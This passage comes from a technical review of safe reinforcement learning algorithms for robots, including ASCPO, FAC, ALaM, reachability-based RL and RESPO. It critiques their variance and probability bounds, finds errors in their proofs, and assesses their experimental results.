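The constraint does support a guarantee that needs no $\psi$, provided that the designer accepts a small overrun $u$. If $J_D+k\sigma^2\le w$, a maximum cost of $w+u$ lies at least $u+k\sigma^2$ above the mean. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of this to $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+(u+k\sigma^2)^2)$, which is largest at $\sigma^2=u/k$. Therefore

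$$P(c_{\max}\ge w+u)\le\frac{1}{1+4ku}.$$

For $k=7$, at least 95% of episodes stay below $w+0.68$. This bound is useful for a car whose crashes have a cost of 20, but not for a robot with a threshold of 0.5 and a largest possible cost of 1, because 1.18 is above any cost the robot can incur. A designer who needs the original threshold to hold can run ASCPO with $w-u$ in place of $w$.

### Bounding the variance of a new policy

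As in SCPO, the algorithm has to judge a new policy from the old policy's data. It reuses SCPO's bound for the mean and adds one for the variance, which Zhao and colleagues split into two parts:

$$\sigma^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\mathrm{Var}(c_{\max}|s_0)\big]}_{\text{within starting states}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{s_0}\big(\mathbb{E}[c_{\max}|s_0]\big)}_{\text{between starting states}}.$$

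Suppose a robot starts close to a hazard or far from it, with equal probability. From the close position its maximum cost is 0 or 0.2 with equal probability, and from the far position it is always 0. The variance of the maximum cost is 0.01 from the close position and 0 from the far one, which average 0.005. The means are 0.1 and 0, and their variance is 0.0025. The overall variance of the maximum cost is the sum of these two parts, 0.0075.

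For the first part, the ASCPO paper uses a recursion that Matthew Sobel published in 1982. With $h$ steps left, the variance from a state equals the variance $\omega_h$ from the next action and transition, plus the average variance from the next state. Applying this repeatedly turns the variance of an episode into a sum of one-step variances, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. A new policy changes both the one-step variances and the visit frequencies.

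The bound on the change in visits ignores how similar the two policies are. It replaces the difference between their visit probabilities with the largest value possible for any two policies, which leaves a penalty of

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{\hat s}\omega_h(\hat s).$$

This penalty remains even if the policy does not change. Suppose that at each of 1,000 steps, there is a state in which the next transition moves the expected final maximum up or down by 0.1. Each $\omega_h$ can then be 0.01, the penalty is 20, and multiplying by $k=7$ gives 140. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the true variance is at most 0.25. APO's corresponding penalty contains the square root of the KL divergence and disappears when the policies are equal.

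Under ASCPO's second theorem, an update never lowers the reward. Like SCPO's reward guarantee, this requires the current policy to satisfy the constraint, which rarely happens with a constant penalty of this size.

A missing absolute value creates an error in the opposite direction. The change in $\omega_h$ includes the average of $A\cdot K$, where $A$ is the old advantage of an action and $K$ is the change in that advantage under the new policy. The proof bounds this by the average of $A$ times the largest possible size of $K$. This bound can fail because $A$ is negative for some actions and positive for others, so its average is close to zero for similar policies even when the average of $A\cdot K$ is not. The inequality holds if $|A|$ replaces $A$. The APO paper contains the same error.

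The second part, the variance between starting states, is the average squared mean minus the square of the overall mean. Zhao and colleagues bound the first term from above and the second from below. The upper bound depends on $\eta(\hat s)$, the change in the expected maximum cost for starting state $\hat s$, and the lower bound reuses SCPO's bounds on the overall mean. When the policies are identical, the two bounds together give this variance exactly.

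### The undiscounted limit

The bounds on $K$ and $\eta$ contain error terms because the new policy visits different states. Zhao and colleagues first derive them with a discount factor. For $\eta$, the error term is

$$\frac{2\epsilon\,(\gamma-\gamma^H)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D_{KL}^{\max},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage and $D_{KL}^{\max}$ the largest KL divergence in any state. The increments of the maximum cost have no discount, so the proof lets $\gamma$ tend to 1. For $H=1000$, the fraction $(\gamma-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)^2$ is about 9,900 at $\gamma=0.99$, 631,000 at $\gamma=0.999$ and 9.5 million at $\gamma=0.9999$. It grows without limit, because the numerator shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$ and the denominator in proportion to its square.

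The 2024 preprint nevertheless gives a finite limit, $\epsilon H(1-H)D_{KL}^{\max}$, and a similar one with $h(1-h)$ for $K$. Both are negative for horizons above one step. An upper bound on an absolute value cannot be negative, and here the supposed error term makes the bound smaller as the policies move further apart. Applying L'Hôpital's rule twice gives the expression for $\eta$, but the second application is invalid because after the first the numerator tends to $1-H$, not zero. The proof justifies the limit by calling the whole expression a polynomial in $\gamma$, but an expression with $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator is not generally a polynomial.

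The divergence is an accident of the derivation. In the step before it, TRPO's lemma bounds the error at step $t$ by $4\alpha\epsilon(1-(1-\alpha)^t)$, where $\alpha$ is the largest total variation divergence in any state. This is at most $4\alpha^2\epsilon t$. Adding it up over an undiscounted episode and applying Pinsker's inequality gives

$$4\alpha^2\epsilon\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}t=2\alpha^2\epsilon H(H-1)\le\epsilon H(H-1)\,D_{KL}^{\max}.$$

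The correct term for $\eta$ is therefore the printed one with its sign reversed. The same calculation gives $2\epsilon(h-1)^2D_{KL}^{\max}$ for $K$, which is about twice the printed term for long horizons. The infinity came only from the simplification to $(\gamma-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)^2$.

In December 2026, Carnegie Mellon University's project page, *State-wise Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, listed a journal for SCPO and a conference for APO but still listed ASCPO only as the 2024 preprint.

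As printed, the high-probability theorem therefore has no valid proof, because a policy can satisfy the printed surrogate bound while its true mean and variance violate the constraint. Once the sign, the factor and the absolute value are corrected, any policy that satisfies the surrogate bound also satisfies $J_D+k\sigma^2\le w$, and Cantelli's inequality applies to it.

The corrected theorem would rarely help. The variance bound includes the sum of $K^2$ over all horizons up to $H$. For $H=1000$ and a divergence of 0.00002 in every state, which adds up to SCPO's limit of 0.02, this sum alone is about $320{,}000\epsilon^2$. Even if no single action could change the expected maximum cost by more than 0.001, the sum would be 0.32, which is more than the largest possible variance for costs between 0 and 1.

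### What the implementation computes

ASCPO keeps SCPO's solver, recovery step and line search, but the variance bound needs further approximations:

| In the theorem | In the implementation |
|---|---|
| Norm of the starting distribution, which equals 1 | A tuned setting |
| Largest possible change $K$ in the advantage | A tuned setting |
| Maximum over all states in the variance bounds | Average over states |
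| Penalties on the KL divergence | Mainly a limit on its average |
| Current variance multiplied by $k$ | Not multiplied by $k$ in the printed formula |

Zhao and colleagues report that estimates of $K$ were unstable and that a fixed value yielded "excellent results". But when the designer tunes $K$ for performance, it is no longer a bound, so the variance term becomes a heuristic penalty.

The last row of the table could matter whenever the threshold is positive, because the solver uses the current policy's distance from the limit. To compute this, the printed formula adds the mean, the variance within starting states and the average squared mean of the starting states. It omits the factor $k$ and doesn't subtract the square of the overall mean. For the robot that starts near a hazard or far from it, the formula gives $0.05+0.005+0.005=0.06$, leaving out the KL divergence penalty, while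 the actual constraint with $k=7$ gives $0.05+7\times0.0075=0.1025$. With $w=0.08$, a program that followed the formula would treat an infeasible policy as feasible. With a threshold of zero, the mistake affects the proposed step but not the test for accepting it, which again only requires that the predicted value not rise.

ASCPO also changes how the network learns to predict future increments. The training target, $c_{\max}-M_t$, never rises during an episode, so Zhao and colleagues penalize the network whenever its prediction rises from one step to the next. In four tasks, the penalty brought costs down faster and reduced the cost rate.

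But a correct prediction sometimes has to rise. In the earlier example of the narrow passage, the expected maximum cost is 0.25 before the robot decides whether to enter and 0.5 once it is inside. The targets within each episode never rise, but their average over episodes does when the robot enters. If the network never predicted a rise, the estimated one-step advantage would be zero or less at every step without a new increment. The estimates would then attribute the danger to the collision and none to the decision to enter. The experiments suggest that the penalty's benefits outweighed this distortion, at least in those four tasks.

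### Experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested ASCPO on 19 tasks with the same seven kinds of robot as before and added moving hazards called "ghosts". They compared it with eleven other methods, including SCPO and two new ones, TRPO-CVaR and CPO-CVaR, which use the conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst episodes. Each method trained for six million steps with two seeds, and every constrained method had a cost limit of zero.

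| Episode cost | ASCPO | SCPO | CPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Hazard-8 | 0.041 | 0.092 | 0.196 | 0.233 (TRPO-FAC) |
| Point-Pillar-4 | 0.234 | 0.251 | 0.296 | 0.198 (TRPO-FAC) |
| Point-Pillar-8 | 0.434 | 3.256 | 0.845 | 0.340 (TRPO-FAC) |
| Point-Ghost-8 | 0.032 | 0.090 | 0.165 | 0.219 (TRPO-FAC) |
| Swimmer-Hazard-1 | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.091 | 0.061 (TRPO-USL) |
| Swimmer-Hazard-8 | 0.763 | 1.009 | 0.811 | 0.578 (TRPO-USL) |
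| Drone-3DHazard-8 | 0.013 | 0.073 | 0.102 | 0.023 (TRPO-SL) |
| Ant-Hazard-8 | 0.201 | 0.298 | 0.328 | 0.356 (TRPO-FAC) |
| Walker-Hazard-8 | 0.194 | 0.276 | 0.322 | 0.285 (PCPO) |

ASCPO had the lowest or joint lowest cost in 14 of 17 tasks, excluding those with the arm and the humanoid, whose tables are nearly identical. Its cost was typically about half of SCPO's. It also reached the goal in some easy tasks where SCPO did not. With one hazard, for example, the point robot had a return of 1.26 with SCPO and 2.34 with ASCPO, which also had a lower cost.

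The swimmer task with eight hazards was a clear exception, with ASCPO eighth of twelve and barely ahead of TRPO. In all three pillar tasks, the ant and walker tasks, and the swimmer tasks with four and eight hazards, ASCPO's costs were also higher than those the same group had published for SCPO a year earlier. They were lower in the three drone tasks and Point-Hazard-8. Whatever else changed between the two papers had as large an effect as the new algorithm.

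The tables do not show how often a policy exceeded the threshold, which is the probability the theorem bounds. For pillars, one can bound the share of episodes with contact, since each has a cost of at least 1. With one pillar, at least 97% of ASCPO's episodes had no contact, but this lower bound is only 77% with four pillars and 57% with eight.

Two smaller tests measure the spread of costs directly. In the first, Zhao and colleagues collected 30,000 steps with each of three seeds for four robots. ASCPO had the lowest mean cost and also kept the highest episode cost low. In the second, they ran the swimmer with one hazard for 50 episodes from each of five starting states and report that ASCPO kept the highest cost within the threshold of zero. If none of these 250 episodes had a violation, the violation rate from those five starting states is probably below about 1.2%. The result is weak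 evidence about other starting states, and it comes from the task in which ASCPO did best. With eight hazards, the same robot had an average episode cost of 0.76.

The paper also combines the three metrics into one score. For each task, it averages the method's return divided by TRPO's, TRPO's episode cost divided by the method's, and the same ratio for the cost rate. ASCPO scored highest by a wide margin, but the episode-cost ratio has no upper limit as the method's cost approaches zero. On Swimmer-Hazard-1, where ASCPO's episode cost rounds to 0.0000, the ratio is above 1,800, so this task alone adds at least 30 points to ASCPO's average over 19 tasks unless the ratio was capped.

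It is also unclear how much of the improvement over SCPO comes from the variance term. ASCPO differs from SCPO in both the constraint and the penalty on rising predictions, and the paper tests only the penalty separately. No experiment varied $k$. A run with $k=0$ and the same penalty would have isolated the effect of the variance term. The term added less than 1% to computing time and memory.

The CVaR methods, which also target bad episodes, did poorly. CPO-CVaR had a higher average episode cost than plain CPO in 14 of the same 17 tasks. This may be because a method that focuses on the worst episodes learns from less data, although an average is not the fairest measure for such a method. Zhao and colleagues also built a version of ASCPO on PPO with a Lagrangian penalty. It had lower costs than a tuned PPO-Lagrangian in four tasks. It needed much less computation than ASCPO but performed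 somewhat worse.

### Constraining the probability directly

A more direct way to control the probability than using a variance is to set the cost to 1 at each step that exceeds the threshold and to 0 at every other step. The expected maximum of this new cost is exactly $P(c_{\max}>w)$, so SCPO with a limit of $1-p$ would enforce $P(c_{\max}\le w)\ge p$ without a variance, a $\psi$ or any dependence on the cost's unit. With this cost, ASCPO only tightens the limit. If a fraction $q$ of episodes has a violation, the variance is $q(1-q)$, and ASCPO's constraint with $k=7$ and $w=0.1$ requires $q$ to be at most 1.3%.

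Mestres and colleagues start from the probability itself in their work on humanoid and aerial robots, which appeared in November 2026. They cite Chen and colleagues (2024) and Paternain and colleagues (2023) for the same constraint. Let $v(\theta)$ be the probability that an episode contains an unsafe state, minus the tolerated probability $\delta$. Because a probability is the average of a quantity that is 0 or 1, its gradient has the same form as that of any other average over episodes:

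$$\nabla v(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{1}_{\text{unsafe}}-b\big)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{\text{unsafe}}$ is 1 if the episode had a violation and $b$ is a constant that reduces noise. The estimate makes every action of an unsafe episode less likely and leaves it to averaging over many episodes to single out the harmful ones.

Their algorithm, RSGF-RL, follows the reward gradient as closely as the constraint allows. It chooses the direction $\xi$ nearest to that gradient among those that satisfy

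$$\alpha\,v(\theta)+\nabla v(\theta)^\top\xi+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le0,$$

and moves the parameters by $h\xi$, where $h$ is a step size and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. If 4% of episodes are unsafe and $\delta$ is 10%, the margin is 0.06. With $\alpha=1$ and $h=0.1$, one update may use up at most a tenth of it. If the policy exceeds $\delta$, the update has to reduce the violation probability. The squared term keeps steps short enough for the linear prediction to remain valid.

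Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each update multiplies the excess over $\delta$ by $1-\alpha h$ until only an estimation error remains. With $\alpha h=0.05$, an initial excess of 20 percentage points falls to about 1.5 points plus that error after 50 updates. If the first policy is safe, the excess never rises above the error during training. Unlike ASCPO's theorem, this one explicitly covers inexact and biased estimates, and its guarantee does not depend on the variance of the cost.

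The theorem requires about 3.5 billion episodes per update for a policy with 8,000 parameters, if single-episode gradient estimates are at most 1 in each component, the sampling error is 0.01, and the chance of failure over 1,000 updates is 1%. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet this condition and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. They also have no tight bounds on the bias of the estimates they used.

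The direct constraint was also abandoned on the robots because it tended to stall learning, which the researchers tentatively attribute to sparse feedback. If 1% of episodes are unsafe, about three quarters of all batches of 30 episodes contain no violation and therefore no information about which actions are dangerous. The researchers switched to the discounted count of unsafe steps, with a cost that also varies among safe states. It is lowest far from the boundary of the safe set and rises toward it, so the robot receives a warning before any violation occurs.

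With this substitute they trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to fly between moving obstacles. While squatting, for example, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.4 meters above the ground. Their plots show the share of episodes with at least one violation, over five seeds. In the squatting task, RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and earned more reward, and it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian with nearly the same reward. Plain PPO with a fixed penalty for violations did about as well as RSGF-RL when the penalty was weighted correctly, but the correct weight differed from task to task. The trained policies then ran on the real humanoid and drone without further training, and the drone avoided the obstacles.

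## Multipliers and reachability values for each state

SCPO limits one number per policy, the maximum cost in each episode averaged over all episodes. Suppose a robot has ten equally likely starting positions, and touching a pillar has a cost of 1. A policy that always hits a pillar from one position and never from the other nine has an expected maximum cost of 0.1, so it meets a limit of 0.1. It would fail under several rival methods, which impose a condition on every starting state.

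From some states, no policy is safe, which creates a problem specific to these methods. For example, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 meters to stop from 10 m/s, so if it starts 5 meters from an obstacle at that speed, it will crash whatever it does. The agent has to identify such states while it learns how to act in the others.

### A penalty for each state

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, call a state feasible if some policy keeps its expected future cost within a budget $d$. Their algorithm, FAC, requires

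$$V_C^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2c_2+\cdots\,\big|\,s_0=s\big]\le d\quad\text{for every feasible starting state }s.$$

A CMDP limits only the average of $V_C^\pi(s)$ over starting states.

Each condition gets its own multiplier $\lambda(s)\ge0$. The obvious Lagrangian would add up $\lambda(s)(V_C^\pi(s)-d)$ over all feasible starting states, but the agent does not know which states those are, and there may be infinitely many. Ma and colleagues therefore multiply each condition by $\mu(s)$, the probability of starting in $s$. This changes nothing where $\mu(s)$ is positive, and it turns the sum into an average that the agent can estimate from samples:

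$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[-V^\pi(s)+\lambda(s)\,(V_C^\pi(s)-d)\big].$$

The policy minimizes $L$ while the multipliers maximize it. A neural network computes $\lambda(s)$ from the state. In *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a software library for autonomous driving, this network ends in a softplus function, which keeps the multiplier positive.

A separate multiplier for each state would follow the usual Lagrangian update, changing by $\alpha\,(V_C^\pi(s)-d)$ at each step but never falling below zero. The multiplier falls to zero at states where the best policy stays below the budget $d$, and settles at a positive value where the budget prevents the policy from earning more reward. At an infeasible state, the cost exceeds $d$ under every policy, so the multiplier grows forever and the policy eventually only reduces cost there, regardless of reward. Ma and colleagues therefore take a very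 large multiplier as a sign that no safe policy exists.

This sign can be misleading in a finite training run. Suppose $d=10$, $\alpha=0.01$, and the best possible future cost from an infeasible state is 12. Under the best policy, the state's multiplier rises by 0.02 per update and takes 100 updates to reach 2. If a half-trained policy still has a future cost of 50 from a feasible state, that state's multiplier reaches 2 in only five updates. Ma and colleagues used 2 as their cutoff for "infinite", which they estimated from the relative sizes of the reward and cost gradients. They illustrate it with one episode from each of two tasks. In one, the multiplier rose above 2 while a moving block was in the robot's way, the robot turned and waited, and the multiplier fell once the block had passed.

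When the budget is zero, a growing multiplier no longer indicates that a state is infeasible, because multipliers can never fall, even at feasible states, and may never converge. Suppose an agent chooses a number $x$, with reward $x$ and cost $x^2$. Only $x=0$ meets the zero budget, but for any positive multiplier $\lambda$ the agent prefers $x=1/(2\lambda)$, which is positive, so the multiplier grows forever even though the state has a safe action.

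### Future cost and the cost of a step

Ma and colleagues call their condition "statewise safety", but it limits the total future cost from a state rather than the cost of each step. In their obstacle-avoidance tasks, an unsafe action costs 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the budget is 10, so a robot could take ten unsafe actions in a row at the start of every episode and still comply. They chose this budget to represent a limit of 10% unsafe actions, or 100 in an episode of 1,000 steps.

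FAC's condition is therefore stricter than SCPO's about where an episode starts but looser about what happens within it, so neither condition implies the other. With a budget of zero, however, FAC's condition allows the same policies as the certain constraint, at least if every starting state is feasible.

In the task where a point robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, Ma and colleagues report these results:

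| Method | Unsafe actions | Episodes above 10%, out of 100 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAC | 6.4% | 3 | 17.1 |
| CPO | 13.2% | 73 | 25.7 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 10.5% | 52 | 18.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 11.1% | 66 | 20.5 |

The Lagrangian methods averaged close to the limit, so about half or more of their episodes exceeded it. But FAC also had a much lower average, and a Lagrangian method with a limit of 6% might have had few bad episodes too. The results of the second task, with a simulated car, are ambiguous in the same way. FAC had 8 bad episodes and PPO-Lagrangian had 47, but FAC also had a lower share of unsafe actions (6.1% against 9.8%) and a lower return (7.5 against 11.0).

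Ma and colleagues also claim, under convexity assumptions, that FAC earns at least as much reward as a method that limits only the average. This conflicts with another of their theorems, by which every policy that meets FAC's condition also meets the average budget if all starting states are feasible. The best of these policies cannot earn more than the best policy under that budget, so both theorems can hold only if the two rewards are equal.

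In general, FAC earns less reward than a method that constrains only the average cost. Suppose there are two equally likely starts and the budget is 1. A shortcut from the first start has a cost of 2 and a reward of 3. An average budget lets the agent take the shortcut every time it begins there, for an average reward of 1.5. FAC lets it do so only half of those times, for 0.75. The proof relies on a false lemma, that minimizing a jointly convex function over one of its variables leaves a concave function. The result is actually convex. For example, minimizing $x^2+y^2$ over $y$ leaves $x^2$.

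FAC earned the most reward in three tasks where robots had to walk under a speed limit. But it used a learning algorithm that reuses old data, while the other methods used TRPO, PPO or CPO, so the multipliers may not be the reason for its higher reward.

In the SCPO paper, Zhao and colleagues dismiss FAC, saying that it needs strong assumptions and "performs poorly in practice". The first criticism is fair, and Ma and colleagues had conceded that the assumptions behind their reward theorem might be "a little strong". The second is harsh, since a TRPO version of FAC was often the safest baseline in the same paper. That comparison also used a limit of zero, at which FAC's multipliers can't decrease.

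### Why the penalties oscillate

Ma and colleagues had admitted a different weakness, that training oscillates and is sensitive to how the multiplier network learns. Even a single multiplier lags behind the policy, as the background section describes. They tried to limit the problem by updating the multipliers a third as often as the policy and training them only once the cost was near its limit.

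A later paper by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in effect partly answers the criticism of FAC, although it does not mention SCPO. Zhang and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote FAC, argue that a network makes the lag worse because states share its parameters. Raising the penalty at a hazard also raises it at nearby safe states, and later updates elsewhere can erase a penalty that the hazard still needs.

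A network with two parameters shows the first effect. Let the multiplier be $w_1+w_2$ at a hazard and $w_1$ at a neighboring state, with both parameters at zero. The hazard exceeds its limit by 1, and the neighbor exactly meets its limit. With separate multipliers and a step size of 0.1, the multipliers would become 0.1 and 0. Gradient ascent on the shared parameters raises both $w_1$ and $w_2$ by 0.1, so the multipliers become 0.2 and 0.1. The hazard's multiplier rises twice as much as it would with separate multipliers, and the neighbor's multiplier rises even though the neighbor meets its limit.

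Their method, the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM), makes two changes. Let $F(s)$ be the amount by which the future cost from $s$ exceeds its limit. The first change adds a quadratic penalty, so that the policy pays

$$\lambda(s)F(s)+\tfrac{\rho}{2}F(s)^2$$

as long as $\lambda(s)+\rho F(s)$ is positive. A small further violation then costs the policy $\lambda(s)+\rho F(s)$ per unit, not just $\lambda(s)$. If $\lambda=1$, $\rho=5$ and the policy suddenly exceeds its limit by 0.4, the effective weight jumps to 3 before the multiplier network has learned anything. The penalty factor $\rho$ grows by 1% at a time while violations remain large, up to a maximum of 5.

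The second change trains the multiplier network by regression. The network learns to output

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\big(0,\ \lambda(s)+\rho F(s)\big),$$

which is what a separate multiplier for each state would become. In the two-parameter example, with $\rho=0.1$, the targets are 0.1 and 0, and a full regression finds $w_1=0$ and $w_2=0.1$, which fits both.

But the first gradient step of this regression points in the same direction as gradient ascent wherever the target is positive. The two methods differ only if the regression continues toward a fixed target. Zhang and colleagues take five steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 after every 200 policy updates, which probably leaves the regression far from a full fit. In their ablation, a version with gradient ascent still oscillated more and performed worse.

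Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge, and that any limit of the sequence of policies is a globally optimal solution. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, an exact solution of the policy problem at every iteration, a network that can represent every multiplier exactly, and a future cost that is convex in the policy. Convexity fails in simple driving problems. If a car can pass an obstacle safely on the left or on the right, the average of the two steering commands sends it straight at the obstacle. They say that their argument needs the convexity assumption, and that the usual way around it is hard to extend to state-wise constraints.

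The proof also requires an optimal multiplier to exist. The example with reward $x$ and cost $x^2$ shows that one may not exist when the limit is zero. In practice, ALaM tolerates a discounted future cost of 0.1, where each unsafe state costs 1. With a discount of 0.99, a guaranteed violation 230 steps ahead would be allowed if the condition applied only to starting states, as in the theory. No unsafe state could occur if the condition held at every state the robot visits, because the future cost from an unsafe state is at least 1. The algorithm trains on visited states, so it is closer to this stricter condition.

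Zhang and colleagues compared ALaM with seven other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and four million steps each. ALaM had the best combination of return and cost in their plot of normalized averages. The comparison with FAC is better controlled than the one in the FAC paper because all the Lagrangian methods used the same underlying learner. FAC fluctuated strongly and had a lower return than ALaM. ALaM's multipliers also made more physical sense. The region of large multipliers around an obstacle widened at higher speeds, where braking takes longer, while FAC's network produced large multipliers almost everywhere.

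### Limiting the worst future violation

A method can also keep the multipliers and change the quantity they apply to. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the sum of future costs with the worst future violation. Their safety measure $h(s)$ is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones, like the distance by which a drone has left its permitted altitude range. They define

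$$V_h^\pi(s)=\max_{t\ge0}h(s_t),\quad s_0=s,$$

and require $V_h^\pi(s)\le0$ for every starting state from which this is possible. In a system without randomness, this is the certain constraint. From the remaining starting states, the agent ignores reward and makes the worst violation as small as it can.

The largest feasible set is the set of states from which some policy can stay safe forever. For a point that can accelerate by at most 0.5 and must keep its position below 5, a state with position $x$ and outward speed $v$ belongs to this set if $x+v^2\le5$, because stopping takes a distance of $v^2$. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names finding this set as the main difficulty of the approach. Yu and colleagues avoid needing to know the set in advance. They apply a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ to all starting states and cap it at a large value, so that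 infeasible states cannot make the objective infinite.

The safety network learns from the discounted recursion of Fisac and colleagues, described earlier, with $h$ in place of the cost. The recursion underestimates the true maximum, which can make an unsafe state appear safe when the safety measure is signed. Suppose a car has a margin of 1, so $h=-1$, until it reaches a state where $h=0.5$ and remains there. The value $j$ steps earlier is $-1+1.5\gamma^j$. For $\gamma=0.99$, this is negative when the car is 41 or more steps away, even though the violation is certain. The penalty starts only when the car is closer, which may be too late if the car is slow to stop.

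Yu and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability 1 to a local optimum of the constrained problem. In the proof, the value networks learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest, so the slower ones can be treated as fixed when analyzing each. The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that some policy is safe from every feasible starting state. It also assumes finitely many states and actions, but takes derivatives with respect to the action, which requires continuous actions. Finally, it treats the solution of the discounted recursion as the true worst violation, so at best the theorem applies to the discounted problem. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are idealized.

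The learned feasible set for the accelerating point closely matched a numerical solution. A simulated drone learned to follow a circle while staying between altitudes of 0.5 and 1.5 without violations. Another method, which used a hand-designed safety function, also stayed within bounds, but only by flying horizontally. In Safety Gym, where the robots receive only sensor readings, the reachability method had the lowest violation rates of those tested. It had more violations early in training because it explores the edge of the feasible set, and Yu and colleagues claim safety only after convergence. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) counts reachability among the most widely used approaches to constraints of this kind and builds on it.

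### Learning the probability of a violation

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) raises three objections to this approach. The approach covers only deterministic systems. From an infeasible state, it minimizes the worst violation but doesn't ensure that the agent returns to safety when it can. And a policy can commit any number of violations smaller than the worst one without changing $V_h$. SCPO has the same weakness after the first violation of an episode.

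Their method, RESPO, learns the probability $\phi^\pi(s)$ that the agent will ever enter an unsafe state from $s$. It satisfies

$$\phi^\pi(s)=\max\big\{\mathbb{1}_{\text{unsafe}}(s),\ \mathbb{E}[\phi^\pi(s')]\big\}.$$

For graded costs, an equation that takes the maximum of a cost and an average gives the wrong answer in random systems. It is exact for the 0/1 cost used here, because no probability exceeds a cost of 1, and a cost of 0 leaves the average unchanged. Averaged over starting states, $\phi^\pi$ equals the expected maximum of this cost. RESPO therefore estimates, without a running maximum, the quantity that SCPO would limit for a 0/1 cost.

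The network $p(s)$ that estimates this probability trains on $\max\{\mathbb{1}_{\text{unsafe}}(s),\gamma p(s')\}$, again with a discount to guarantee convergence. For $\gamma=0.99$, a certain violation 100 steps ahead gives $p=0.37$. RESPO does not constrain $p$. It uses $p$ to decide how much reward should count in each state, and the policy minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\Big[(1-p(s))\big(-V^\pi(s)+\lambda V_C^\pi(s)\big)+p(s)\,V_C^\pi(s)\Big].$$

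Where $p=0$, this is an ordinary Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero, and where $p=1$, only the cost matters. $V_C^\pi$ counts every violation, so repeated violations are no longer ignored.

In theory, $p$ should be the violation probability of the safest possible policy, so that the agent gives up on reward only where safety cannot be achieved. But the recursion evaluates the current policy and doesn't search for a safer one. To compensate, Ganai and colleagues set the learning rate of $p$ below the policy's and above the multiplier's. When they moved it outside this range in either direction, the policy became too cautious and earned little reward.

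Their convergence theorem also guarantees convergence to a local optimum with probability 1 and covers random dynamics and policies. It requires finitely many states and actions, four separate time scales, and a single policy that has zero cost from every starting state where zero cost is possible. They call the last condition "strict feasibility", but no policy can have a cost below zero, so the condition does not rule out multipliers that grow without bound. The algorithm prevents this by keeping the multiplier's parameters within a bounded set.

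Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on six tasks, including simulated drones, running robots and Safety Gym. It usually earned the most reward of the safe methods and had no violations with the running "half-cheetah". On the button task, the method of Yu and colleagues earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. With a limit of zero, FAC was safe but earned little reward, as expected from multipliers that can't fall, and PPO-Lagrangian earned almost none. When Ganai and colleagues replaced $V_C$ with the worst violation $V_h$ inside RESPO, costs rose sharply, which supports their objection about uncounted violations.

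### Raising reward and lowering risk in the same update

None of these convergence theorems describes a single update. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* does. It gives each state an unsafety score $u(s)$ between 0 and 1 that grows with the size of the violation, and defines the long-term risk by

$$F^\pi(s)=u(s)+\gamma\,(1-u(s))\,\mathbb{E}\big[F^\pi(s')\big].$$

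If $u$ were always 0 or 1, this would equal RESPO's discounted estimate $p$. With graded scores, a slightly unsafe state adds a little risk and leaves most of the weight on the states that follow.

The algorithm computes one gradient that raises the expected return and another that lowers the average risk over starting states. If they conflict, it removes from each the component that opposes the other. Suppose the reward gradient is $(1,0)$ and the safety gradient is $(-0.6,0.8)$. Removing the conflicting parts leaves $(0.64,0.48)$ and $(0,0.8)$. Their average, $(0.32,0.64)$, makes an acute angle with both original gradients, so a small enough step in this direction improves both objectives.

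The paper proves that a step size below $1/(2L)$ is small enough, where $L$ is the larger of two constants that limit how quickly the gradients change. This bound does not depend on how severely the gradients conflict. The theorem requires exact gradients and does not cover gradients that are almost opposite. In that case, the algorithm follows only the safety gradient, and the reward may fall.

A further theorem guarantees that the policy comes within a chosen tolerance of the lowest possible risk after a finite number of updates and stays there, provided that the safety gradient never becomes small while the risk is still well above its minimum. This assumption keeps the policy from getting stuck at a higher risk. With every constant of the problem set to 1 and all tolerances to 0.01, the bound on the number of updates is about 256 trillion, while the braking experiment used 1,600.

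In that experiment, the policy was safe from all 15 starting states tested, and its task cost averaged 1.05% above the optimum. CPO was also safe, but its task cost was 39% above the optimum. In Safety-Gymnasium, the new method had violations in 4.9% of episodes with the point robot, compared with 50% for CPO, and its return was slightly higher. With the race car, the new method had the lowest violation rate, 4.5%, but its return was 13.9, compared with 17.7 for CPO.

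### How the guarantees compare with SCPO's

None of these methods needs to know the dynamics in advance, but some of the proofs assume that the dynamics are not random.

| Method | What it limits | Random dynamics in the theory | Proved for one update | Proved for long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCPO | Maximum cost, averaged over episodes | Yes | The new policy meets the limit, with exact quantities and the divergence reversed | Nothing beyond repeating the update |
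| FAC | Discounted future cost from each feasible start | Yes | Nothing | Multipliers diverge at infeasible starts |
| ALaM | The same | No | Nothing | Global optimum, if the problem is convex |
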